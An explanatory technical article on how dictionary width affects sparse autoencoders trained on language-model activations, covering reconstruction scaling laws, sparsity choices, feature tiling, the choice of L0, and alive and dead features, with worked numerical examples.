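# Choosing and judging dictionary size in sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, sparsity, alive features and feature reliability

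## What a sparse autoencoder is and what widening it means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models because the models' own units are hard to read. They must choose the dictionary's size before training. A larger dictionary usually allows a closer reconstruction of the internal state, but closer reconstruction does not guarantee better features.

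### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The list at a chosen point in the model is the activation for that token. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many sparse autoencoder experiments use, the list has 768 entries, so each token becomes a point in 768-dimensional space.

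Most individual neurons, each of which is one entry in the activation vector, don't stand for a single thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, in a small one-layer language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) give superposition as their motive for using SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

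A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*, so a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere, and activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference matters less when concepts are rare, because two overlapping ones seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this trade-off in a tiny network that had to store five synthetic quantities in two dimensions. When the quantities were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

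Recovering the stored values accurately takes more than a linear map. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, with two rare quantities stored on a single line. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each quantity unexplained. With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the unexplained share shrinks towards nothing as the two quantities become rarer.

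These results come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. SAEs are designed on the working assumption that superposition also occurs in real networks.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to learn that set from many activations. An SAE does this with an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

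For an activation *x* with *d* entries and a dictionary of *n* features, the SAE computes

scores: a = E x + b

code: f = σ(a)

reconstruction: x̂ = D f + c

The encoder matrix E and the bias b give every feature a score, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's value in the code, plus a constant c. A feature (a "latent" in many papers) is one coordinate of the code together with its decoder direction. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, call it a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed concept, a caution worth keeping throughout.

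Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

averaged over a large set of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Meaning appears nowhere in this formula. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, put the point, the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and whether the SAE has recovered some particular structure is a separate matter.

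Recovering 131,072 numbers from 512 would be impossible if most of them were not zero. Even with this sparsity, finding an exact solution is computationally intractable in general, and an SAE only approximates one in a single pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues saw this weaker method as an advantage because a more powerful search might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

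### Four ways of enforcing sparsity

SAE types differ mainly in σ and S, and so in the selection cutoff, the score a feature must exceed to be active.

The original recipe uses a ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values, for S. The ReLU's cutoff is fixed at zero for every feature on every input, so training has to adjust the scores instead. L1 penalises the size of the values as well as the number of active features. As a result, the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE can also lower the penalty, without changing anything else, by shrinking its code and lengthening its decoder columns to match. Fixing the columns at length one prevents this.

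TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* highest scores on each input, setting the rest to zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). The cutoff changes from input to input because it depends on the other features' scores. A ReLU usually follows the selection and sets any negative scores to zero. Gao and colleagues found that it made no visible difference to training, because the *k* largest scores were almost always positive for reasonable choices of *k*. Huang and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 SAEs with *k* between 32 and 128, report that the *k*th largest score is frequently negative as *k* grows. It is therefore safer to treat *k* as the maximum number of active features than as the exact number.

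BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the scores of *m* inputs and keep the *m* × *k* largest, so simpler inputs can use fewer features and leave more for the others. In one of their SAEs, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. During training, the cutoff therefore depends on which inputs are in the batch. After training, they replace it with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive value kept in each of many batches.

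A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate positive threshold for each feature and applies it to every input. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, so selecting the active features no longer distorts their sizes. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the number of active features directly. On any one input, a tiny change in a threshold does not change that number, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. They instead estimate a gradient from the scores close to the threshold.

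With TopK and BatchTopK, the user sets the average number of active features more or less directly. With L1 and JumpReLU, that number results from training, so the user tunes λ to bring it near a target, and it can still end up some way off. In *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generating models, TopK SAEs averaged 64 active features in every configuration. The L1 SAEs ranged from 56.4 to 121.4 and the JumpReLU SAEs from 51.0 to 225.6, although pilot runs were used to target a common range for all of them.

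### A worked example

A small example uses activations with three entries and a TopK SAE with six features and *k* = 2. The decoder directions are the positive and negative directions along each axis. Each feature's score is the activation's component along its decoder direction, minus 0.2. Input A is (2.0, 0.9, 0.7) and input B is (2.0, 0.1, 0.05).

| Feature | Direction | Score on A | Code on A | Score on B | Code on B |
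|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + first axis | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | − first axis | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | + second axis | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | − second axis | −1.1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | + third axis | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | − third axis | −0.9 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

On input A, the SAE selects features 1 and 3. Both scores are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0.7, 0) and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.57. Most of the error comes from omitting feature 5, which has a positive score but ranks below feature 3. With *k* = 3, feature 5 would be active and the error would drop to 0.12. Feature 3's score is 0.2 above the cutoff of 0.5, and this difference is its active margin.

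On input B, features 1 and 3 again have the two highest scores, but feature 3 now scores −0.1, so the ReLU zeroes it after selection and only feature 1 is active. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0, 0) and the squared error is 0.0525.

The standard vocabulary can be read off the same example, treating A and B as the whole evaluation set.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Number of features in the dictionary, dead ones included | 6 |
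| Active budget (*k*) | Number of features a TopK SAE may select on each input | 2 |
| L0 | Average number of features active per input, whatever the SAE type | 1.5 |
| Reconstruction error | Squared difference between activation and reconstruction, averaged over inputs | 0.31 |
| Explained variance | One minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations | −0.17 |
| Firing frequency | Share of inputs on which a given feature is active | 100% for feature 1, 50% for feature 3, 0% for the rest |
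| Alive coverage | Share of the dictionary's features that fire at least once on the evaluation set | 2 of 6 |

The explained variance is negative because A and B are so similar that always guessing their average would give a smaller error than this SAE does. Explained variance depends on the spread of the data as well as on the error. Gao and colleagues report the SAE's error divided by the error of guessing the average, which equals one minus the explained variance.

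A feature is alive if it fires at least once and dead otherwise, but the classification depends on how much text one checks, because a short evaluation set will make rare features look dead. Huang and colleagues count a feature as alive if it has a positive value on at least one activation vector, while Gao and colleagues call it dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.

### Why a wider dictionary has rarer features

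Write pᵢ for the firing frequency of feature *i*. Adding the frequencies of all *n* features gives the average number of features active per input, which is L0. The average frequency is therefore L0 / *n*, and since a TopK SAE never has more than *k* features active,

average firing frequency ≤ k / n

In the example, 1.5 / 6 is 25% and the bound is 33%. Huang and colleagues compare a GPT-2 SAE of width 3,072 and *k* = 32 with one of width 12,288 and *k* = 128. The bound is 1.04% for both, because width and *k* both grew fourfold. If *k* had stayed at 32, the bound would have fallen to 0.26%. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, keep *k* at 64 while width grows from 16,384 to 65,536, so the bound falls from 0.39% to 0.10%.

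So widening the dictionary at a fixed *k* makes the average feature fire less often, whatever the features mean. The bound applies only to the average, and a single feature can fire far more or less often. If ten features fired on every input at *k* = 32 and width 3,072, the remaining 3,062 would share 22 places and fire on at most 0.72% of inputs on average. Dead features raise the average rate among live ones, because the same firings are spread over fewer features.

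Rare features are also harder to test. Huang and colleagues class a feature as rare if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, and they leave anything rarer out of their reliability averages because there are too few examples. The average feature, at 0.26%, would fall below the 0.5% cutoff.

### What width is meant to buy

Language models handle an enormous number of concepts, so Gao and colleagues conclude that an SAE has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. A narrow dictionary has to merge or miss fine distinctions, and the hope is that a wide one gives each its own feature. Reconstruction also tends to improve with width, regularly enough for Gao and colleagues to fit scaling laws to it. But there is no target width for a trained language model because, as Shi and colleagues note, its true features are usually unknown.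 Researchers can count the true features in a synthetic experiment, where these are the directions they chose to generate the data from.

In practice people judge a wider SAE mostly by its reconstruction error (or explained variance), its L0 and its number of alive features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single easily measured indicator of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They used reconstruction error and the number and firing rates of alive features, along with manual inspection and toy models with known answers.

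Reconstruction error and L0 are not enough to judge whether a wider dictionary is better, as an extreme case from Gao and colleagues shows. In an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, features could cover the activation space so densely that every activation has its own. Reconstruction would be perfect and the code as sparse as possible, but the dictionary would be a lookup table, with no information about how activations are built from shared parts. No real SAE is like this. However, widening a dictionary can move it towards a lookup table as well as towards finer concepts, and error and L0 improve either way.

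Whether the added features are good depends on their reliability, which can mean three things. The first is sensitivity, the probability that a feature fires again when the same meaning or trigger appears in new text. The second is seed stability, the probability that a similar feature appears when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start. The third is whether the feature matches a real concept, something present in the text or used by the model.

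A feature can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. A dictionary for a second, separately trained language model contained a close counterpart, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activity. The feature did very well on both measures, but it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a feature's recurrence across training runs does not by itself show that the feature is meaningful. They also point out that a feature for a particular word may stop firing when that word is replaced with another, so a low score on paraphrases may only show that the feature tracks wording.

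## Comparing reconstruction across widths

A wider dictionary nearly always reconstructs activations better than a narrower one. L0, training length and evaluation text also affect reconstruction error, so they must be held constant to isolate the effect of width.

### Setting up the comparison

Comparing reconstruction across widths requires matching L0, because each extra active feature gives an SAE another direction to build the activation from, so the SAE with the higher L0 has an advantage at any width. For TopK and BatchTopK, training both widths with the same *k* is enough. For L1 and JumpReLU, one trains several SAEs at each width with different values of λ, then compares the two curves of error against L0 at a shared L0. Gao and colleagues did this by drawing straight lines between the measured points on logarithmic axes. Changing *k* after training is a poor substitute for training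 at the desired *k*, because in their tests a TopK SAE's error kept falling for values slightly above its training *k* and then rose substantially.

The two SAEs also have to reach a comparable point in training, and a wider one takes longer to get there. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops falling grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where *n* is the width. A fourfold widening therefore needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The encoder's compute per token grows in proportion to width, so the whole run takes nine to ten times the compute. The learning rate must also be lower, because the largest one that converged was proportional to 1/√n. If both SAEs train on the same number of tokens, the wider one will probably not reach its lowest error, and the comparison will understate how much width improves reconstruction.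 Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their own 16-million-feature SAE to convergence, so they left it out of that series.

Even at convergence, the average feature in a wider SAE has had fewer training examples. With *k* fixed, quadrupling the width makes the average feature fire a quarter as often. Convergence takes only 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens, so the average feature gets about 60% as many examples. Gao and colleagues note that this trend in training tokens must break at some width, since the number of examples per feature would otherwise approach zero.

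Both SAEs should then process the same held-out text. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) dropped the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Including them makes average reconstruction look better.

Explained variance is the first number to report. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the language model relies on that direction. The second number addresses this by measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer and the later layers run as usual. This is usually reported as the rise in cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to the token that actually came next.

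Reporting this rise in loss directly is better than converting it to "loss recovered", a percentage on which 100% is the unmodified model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. Setting the activation to zero damages the model so much that even a poor SAE can get a high percentage. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

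When comparing widths of one SAE type, the language-model loss gives mostly the same information as the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. A wider SAE that lowers the error without changing the loss would break that pattern and is worth investigating. The loss is more useful for comparing SAE types, because at equal error, TopK SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than the other types did.

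### What a fourfold widening buys

Gao and colleagues published two forms of scaling law for SAEs in 2024. The first, a power law plus a constant, gives the lowest error an SAE can reach with a given amount of compute, whether or not training has converged. They considered it an arguably unprincipled guide to choosing a width, because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck and so reaches a low error more easily, whereas SAEs are trained to obtain features.

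The second form describes SAEs trained to convergence and depends on both width and *k*:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4, the fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is one minus the explained variance. The formula only holds for small *k*, since reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the dimension of the activation.

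At fixed *k*, the first term of the formula is a power law in width, proportional to n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), and the second is a constant. The table applies the formula to an increase in width from 65,536 to 262,144 features.

| *k* | Width term at 65,536 | Width term at 262,144 | Constant term | Total error at 65,536 | Total error at 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.199 | 0.445 | 0.395 |
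| 64 | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.401 | 0.351 |
| 128 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.313 |

Quadrupling the number of features raises explained variance by about five percentage points at each *k*. The next fourfold widening, to about a million features, would add four points at *k* = 32. The gains start small and shrink slowly. Halving the width term takes about 71 times as many features at *k* = 32 and 23 times as many at *k* = 128. These figures are for one layer of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same *k*, SAEs trained on larger language models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

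### Raising width and *k* together

People often widen a dictionary and raise *k* together, as in the GPT-2 SAEs that Huang and colleagues compared. This keeps the upper limit on the average firing frequency unchanged.

In the table, going from 65,536 features at *k* = 32 to 262,144 features at *k* = 128 lowers the error by 0.132, from 0.445 to 0.313. Widening alone, with *k* still at 32, lowers it by 0.050, while raising *k* alone, with the width still at 65,536, lowers it by 0.083. Raising *k* alone therefore achieves more than 60% of the apparent benefit of the bigger dictionary. *k* also affects sensitivity and seed stability, so changing it together with the width confounds every later check as well.

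The remedy is to train all four combinations of the two widths and the two values of *k*. If that takes too much compute, the most useful addition is a third SAE with the larger width and the original *k*, because it splits the total change into a step where only width changes and a step where only *k* changes.

### The error that remains at any width

The constant term surprised Gao and colleagues, who had not been sure there should be one. They suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features and, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly learn.

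Engels and colleagues examined the leftover error using Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, at an L0 of about 60, they fitted this curve to the unexplained share of the variance at width *W*:

0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317

The formula gives a remaining error of 0.31 at 16,384 features and 0.22 at a million. At a million features, the constant makes up about 85% of the error, and three more fourfold widenings would together reduce the error by less than 0.03. The constant in Gao and colleagues' formula at *k* = 64 is almost the same, at 0.188, but the models and the treatment of the activations differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

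To examine what SAEs fail to reconstruct, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector (the activation minus its reconstruction) from the activation. If an SAE lacks a feature for some direction, its error along that direction is the activation's component there, which a linear map can predict. Missing concepts should therefore show up in the predictable part of the error, which they call linear error. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

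The unpredictable part, or nonlinear error, instead stayed at about 0.122 of the activation's variance at layer 20 across all the widths tested at an L0 of about 60. Since the fitted floor is 0.186, some linear error would also remain in even the widest SAEs if the curve holds. When new SAEs were trained on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear error left slightly more variance unexplained (59%, against 54%), and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. A stronger search for the best active features in the same dictionary lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. These results suggest that the nonlinear part holds fewer concepts that a wider dictionary could still pick up. It still matters to the language model, because restoring it to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in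 proportion to its size.

The floor is an extrapolation from SAEs of up to a million features, so it is less certain than a constant in a formula would suggest. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. The nonlinear error also falls as L0 rises, consistent with the negative η in Gao and colleagues' formula. The floor therefore depends on the layer and L0, and someone planning a very wide SAE can estimate it by fitting a curve to three or four narrower ones.

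Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well, though less well as the gap in width grew. Wider SAEs mostly have large errors on the same text as narrow ones, but their errors are smaller.

### Covering a space without finding concepts

A lower error in a wider SAE may mean that it has found more concepts. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence for this on GPT-2 small, where they found that wider SAEs generally did better on other measures too, such as whether a single feature could predict a known property of the text. But the error can also fall for reasons that have little to do with new concepts.

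In their limit case, an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 works as a lookup table. With the starting weights they use, an infinitely wide TopK SAE is already optimal before training, because randomly chosen directions reconstruct everything if there are enough of them. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this would take far more directions than any real dictionary has, so the limit case alone is a weak reason to distrust a real SAE. But covering a small part of the space takes far fewer directions, and activations may contain such parts. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found concepts arranged in circles inside the language models Mistral and Llama.

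Suppose a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle of radius one, and a TopK SAE with *k* = 1 has evenly spaced features around it. Each point activates the nearest feature, and if the angle between them is θ, the squared error is sin²θ. Averaging over the circle gives:

| Features | Arc each feature covers | Average squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 81.8% |
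| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 99.4% |

As features are added, L0 stays at 1 and explained variance climbs towards 100%, but the features still represent only one concept. They divide it into shorter and shorter stretches, a pattern researchers call tiling. Some of these stretches might be useful (twelve features could correspond to months), but reconstruction error doesn't reward a useful division over an arbitrary one.

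Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle and show the results for 4, 8 and 24 features. As features were added, each covered a shorter arc and the training loss fell slightly, levelling off only after dozens of features. The L1 penalty is one reason the loss kept falling. Four features along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points then need two of them, and their activations sum to 4/π ≈ 1.27 on average, whereas a single feature pointing straight at a data point needs an activation of only 1.

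A dictionary has a fixed number of features, so those used on the circle are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They rank concepts by frequency and assume that the frequency of the *i*th is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that concepts become rare more quickly down the list. They also assume that when the SAE uses *m* features for a concept, its loss on that concept is proportional to m^−β. When β is small, each extra feature reduces the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

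The best allocation equalises the benefit of one more feature across concepts, which makes the number of features for the *i*th concept proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to width, as people hope. If β is smaller than α, most of the added features tile the common concepts, and the number of concepts found grows only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α).

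With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, that power is 0.7, and a dictionary four times as wide finds 2.6 times as many concepts. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most frequent concept a manifold (a continuous shape such as a circle or sphere) and gave every other concept a single direction. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts. The loss follows a power law in width in both cases, so you cannot tell from a smooth scaling curve which case applies.

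Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs are in the bad case, though the values in the example above fall within their rough estimates. Firing frequencies in Gemma Scope suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, and hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. But all points on a hollow sphere have the same length, whereas the strength of a concept varies in real models. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped at about two features per dimension, which would be four for a circle. This is the best evidence against the worry, but it comes from L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. It may not carry over to the TopK example above, because stretching a point there does not change which feature is nearest to it.

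Tiling should also be detectable in a trained SAE, because neighbouring tiles point in nearly the same direction. One can check for it by computing the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction and the closest other one. Michaud and colleagues did not find a large share of features with near-identical neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97, and in the one they examined further, the neighbours of these features were all dead. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, had many more close pairs, but those could be duplicates. The check takes little compute and is worth running on any SAE that is much wider than its predecessor.

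### When the correct dictionary has the higher error

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) constructed an example where this rule picks the wrong dictionary.

In one experiment, BatchTopK SAEs of width 50 were trained on synthetic data generated from 50 true features. These features were at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 11 active at once and random correlations between them. The SAE recovered the true features exactly at an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them correctly at 18, but at 5 every feature it learned was a mixture of several true ones. An SAE built by hand from the 50 true features had an error of 4.88 at an L0 of 5, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE had the lower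 error at every L0 below 11, so the correct dictionary looks worse over that range when judged by reconstruction.

A smaller case from their proof shows why. There are two true features of equal strength. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE may use only one feature per input. With the correct dictionary, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the second true feature entirely in the second group, so its average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Tilting the dictionary's first feature towards the second, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error in the first group from 0 to 0.308 but lowers it in the second from 1 to 0.077, which reduces the average to 0.154. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

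Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for a simplified TopK SAE, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if some inputs have more than *k* active true features. This condition probably holds in language at almost any practical *k*, because some tokens involve far more concepts than others. But the pressure away from the correct dictionary depends on how often this happens, so a *k* that is too small for a few inputs does much less damage than one that is too small for most.

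The mixing follows the correlations in the data. One toy-model experiment used five true features, two active on average, with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2. Training started from the correct solution, and the correlation between the first true feature and the other four was varied.

The SAE's features for those four each took on some of the first one's direction when the correlation was positive, and some of the opposite direction when it was negative. There was no mixing when there was no correlation. A dictionary with too few features also causes mixing, which is a separate fault from too low an L0.

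The example is limited as evidence against the plot. The reversal occurs only below the true L0. The toy data are also simpler than language, since each concept is a single direction at right angles to the others. And at an L0 of 5, the hand-built SAE leaves out more than half of the true features active on a typical input, so neither SAE describes the data well. The example does rule out using the plot to make the final choice between dictionaries when nobody knows whether L0 is high enough. The plot can still reveal a failed or unfinished training run. Gao and colleagues, who used such plots, said that improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not the end goal.

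### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features. If many features contain a piece of the same concept, their decoder directions become more alike. So one trains SAEs of the same width at a range of L0 values and computes for each

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*. In the 50-feature toy model the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11.

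They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores were also best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that predict a property of the text from a few features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. The L0 of about 60 at which Engels and colleagues measured their error floor would also be low by this standard, though their main example was a larger model.

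The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range that included its minimum, and the useful sign was the bend just before the sharp rise. There may be no single best L0, since at 750 some features appeared to fire too often and others too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining c_dec with practical tests where these exist. If L0 changes during training, it should start high. In the toy model, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the true features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

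The suitable L0 also depends on width, which complicates comparing SAEs at the same L0. Reducing the toy SAE from 50 features to 25 lowered the best L0 from 11 to about 7.6, because a narrow dictionary has fewer concepts to represent on each input. A shared L0 can therefore suit the narrow SAE but be too low for the wide one, whose lower error may then come partly from mixing. Attributing a change in error to width still requires matching L0, but the comparison should cover several L0 values, including at least one above the bend in the wider SAE's c_dec curve.

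## Counting alive features and what they cover

A feature that never fires contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so deleting every dead feature from a dictionary would not change the SAE's reconstructions on the evaluation set. The number of alive features is therefore a better guide to a dictionary's working size than its width.

### How the rule changes the count

Counting alive features takes one pass over held-out text to record how often each feature has a positive value. Common rules count a feature as alive if it fires at least once on the evaluation set, meets a minimum firing rate, or has fired within a recent window of tokens.

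The definition of a dead feature matters most for features that rarely fire. In the main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed, 168 of 4,096 features fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and looked unusual in other ways. Counting only the features that never fired gives a dead share of 4%, and including the ultra-rare ones raises it to 11%.

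Gao and colleagues' 10-million-token window is suitable during training, because the SAE's weights are still changing and a feature that fired often at the start may have stopped firing.

The table applies all three rules to an invented dictionary of eight features. The evaluation set has a million tokens, and the minimum rate is one firing per million tokens, measured over the last 100 million tokens of training.

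| Feature | Firings in last 100M training tokens | Firings in last 10M training tokens | Firings in 1M evaluation tokens | Fired on evaluation set? | Fires at least once per million? | Fired in last 10M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | alive | alive | alive |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 8 | alive | alive | alive |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | 0 | dead | alive | dead |
| 4 | 150 | 14 | 0 | dead | alive | alive |
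| 5 | 40 | 3 | 1 | alive | dead | alive |
| 6 | 30 | 2 | 0 | dead | dead | alive |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | dead | dead | dead |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead | dead | dead |
| Alive | | | | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Feature 3 fired 500 times and then stopped, which its long-run rate doesn't show. Feature 4 still fires, but the evaluation set was too short to include any of its activations.

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability *p*, the chance that it stays silent for *N* tokens and is wrongly counted as dead is about e^(−pN). A feature that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of one million tokens and a 5% chance in a sample of three million. Real firings cluster in particular documents, so a safe sample is larger than the formula gives.

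A comparison of two widths should use the same rule and the same text for both. Even then, a short sample will undercount the wider SAE more, because its features fire less often on average. One can check this by recounting at one, two, five and ten million tokens. If the wider SAE's count is still rising at ten million, the sample is too small.

### No activation, no gradient

Features die because training can only adjust a feature that fires. Each update depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. If a feature's value on an input is zero, its decoder direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the gradient for that direction is zero. The feature's encoder weights affect the loss only through its value. When the ReLU or the TopK selection holds that value at zero, a small change in those weights doesn't change the loss, so their gradient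 is also zero.

A feature that never fires on the training inputs therefore receives no updates from the reconstruction loss. It can only start firing again if something else changes. In a TopK SAE, other features' scores may fall and let it into the top *k*. Many SAEs also subtract the constant c from the activation before scoring features and add it back in the decoder, so a change in c shifts every feature's score, including those of dead features.

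This explains why dead features stay dead, but not why so many die in the first place. Two papers from 2026 give different explanations for that.

### Activation outliers

Simon, Adams and Zou trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to activation outliers, which are entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly the same on every input.

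Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a starting weight of −0.01 on that entry gets −10 from it on every input. The other entries can't make up the difference, so the feature never fires. With a weight of +0.01, it fires on everything. In general, a feature with encoder weights *w* starts with the score

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The first part is the same on every input and the second depends on the content. Which part dominates depends on

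γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ contains the standard deviation of each entry.

Simon and colleagues derive formulas for the share of features that are dead before training begins, when the weights are random. The share that never score above zero on *N* inputs is roughly Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. In a TopK SAE of width *n*, the share that never reach the top *k* is roughly Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). For 100,000 inputs, 8,192 features, *k* = 64 and γ = 5, the formulas give 20% that never score above zero and 94% that never reach the top *k*, including the 20%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

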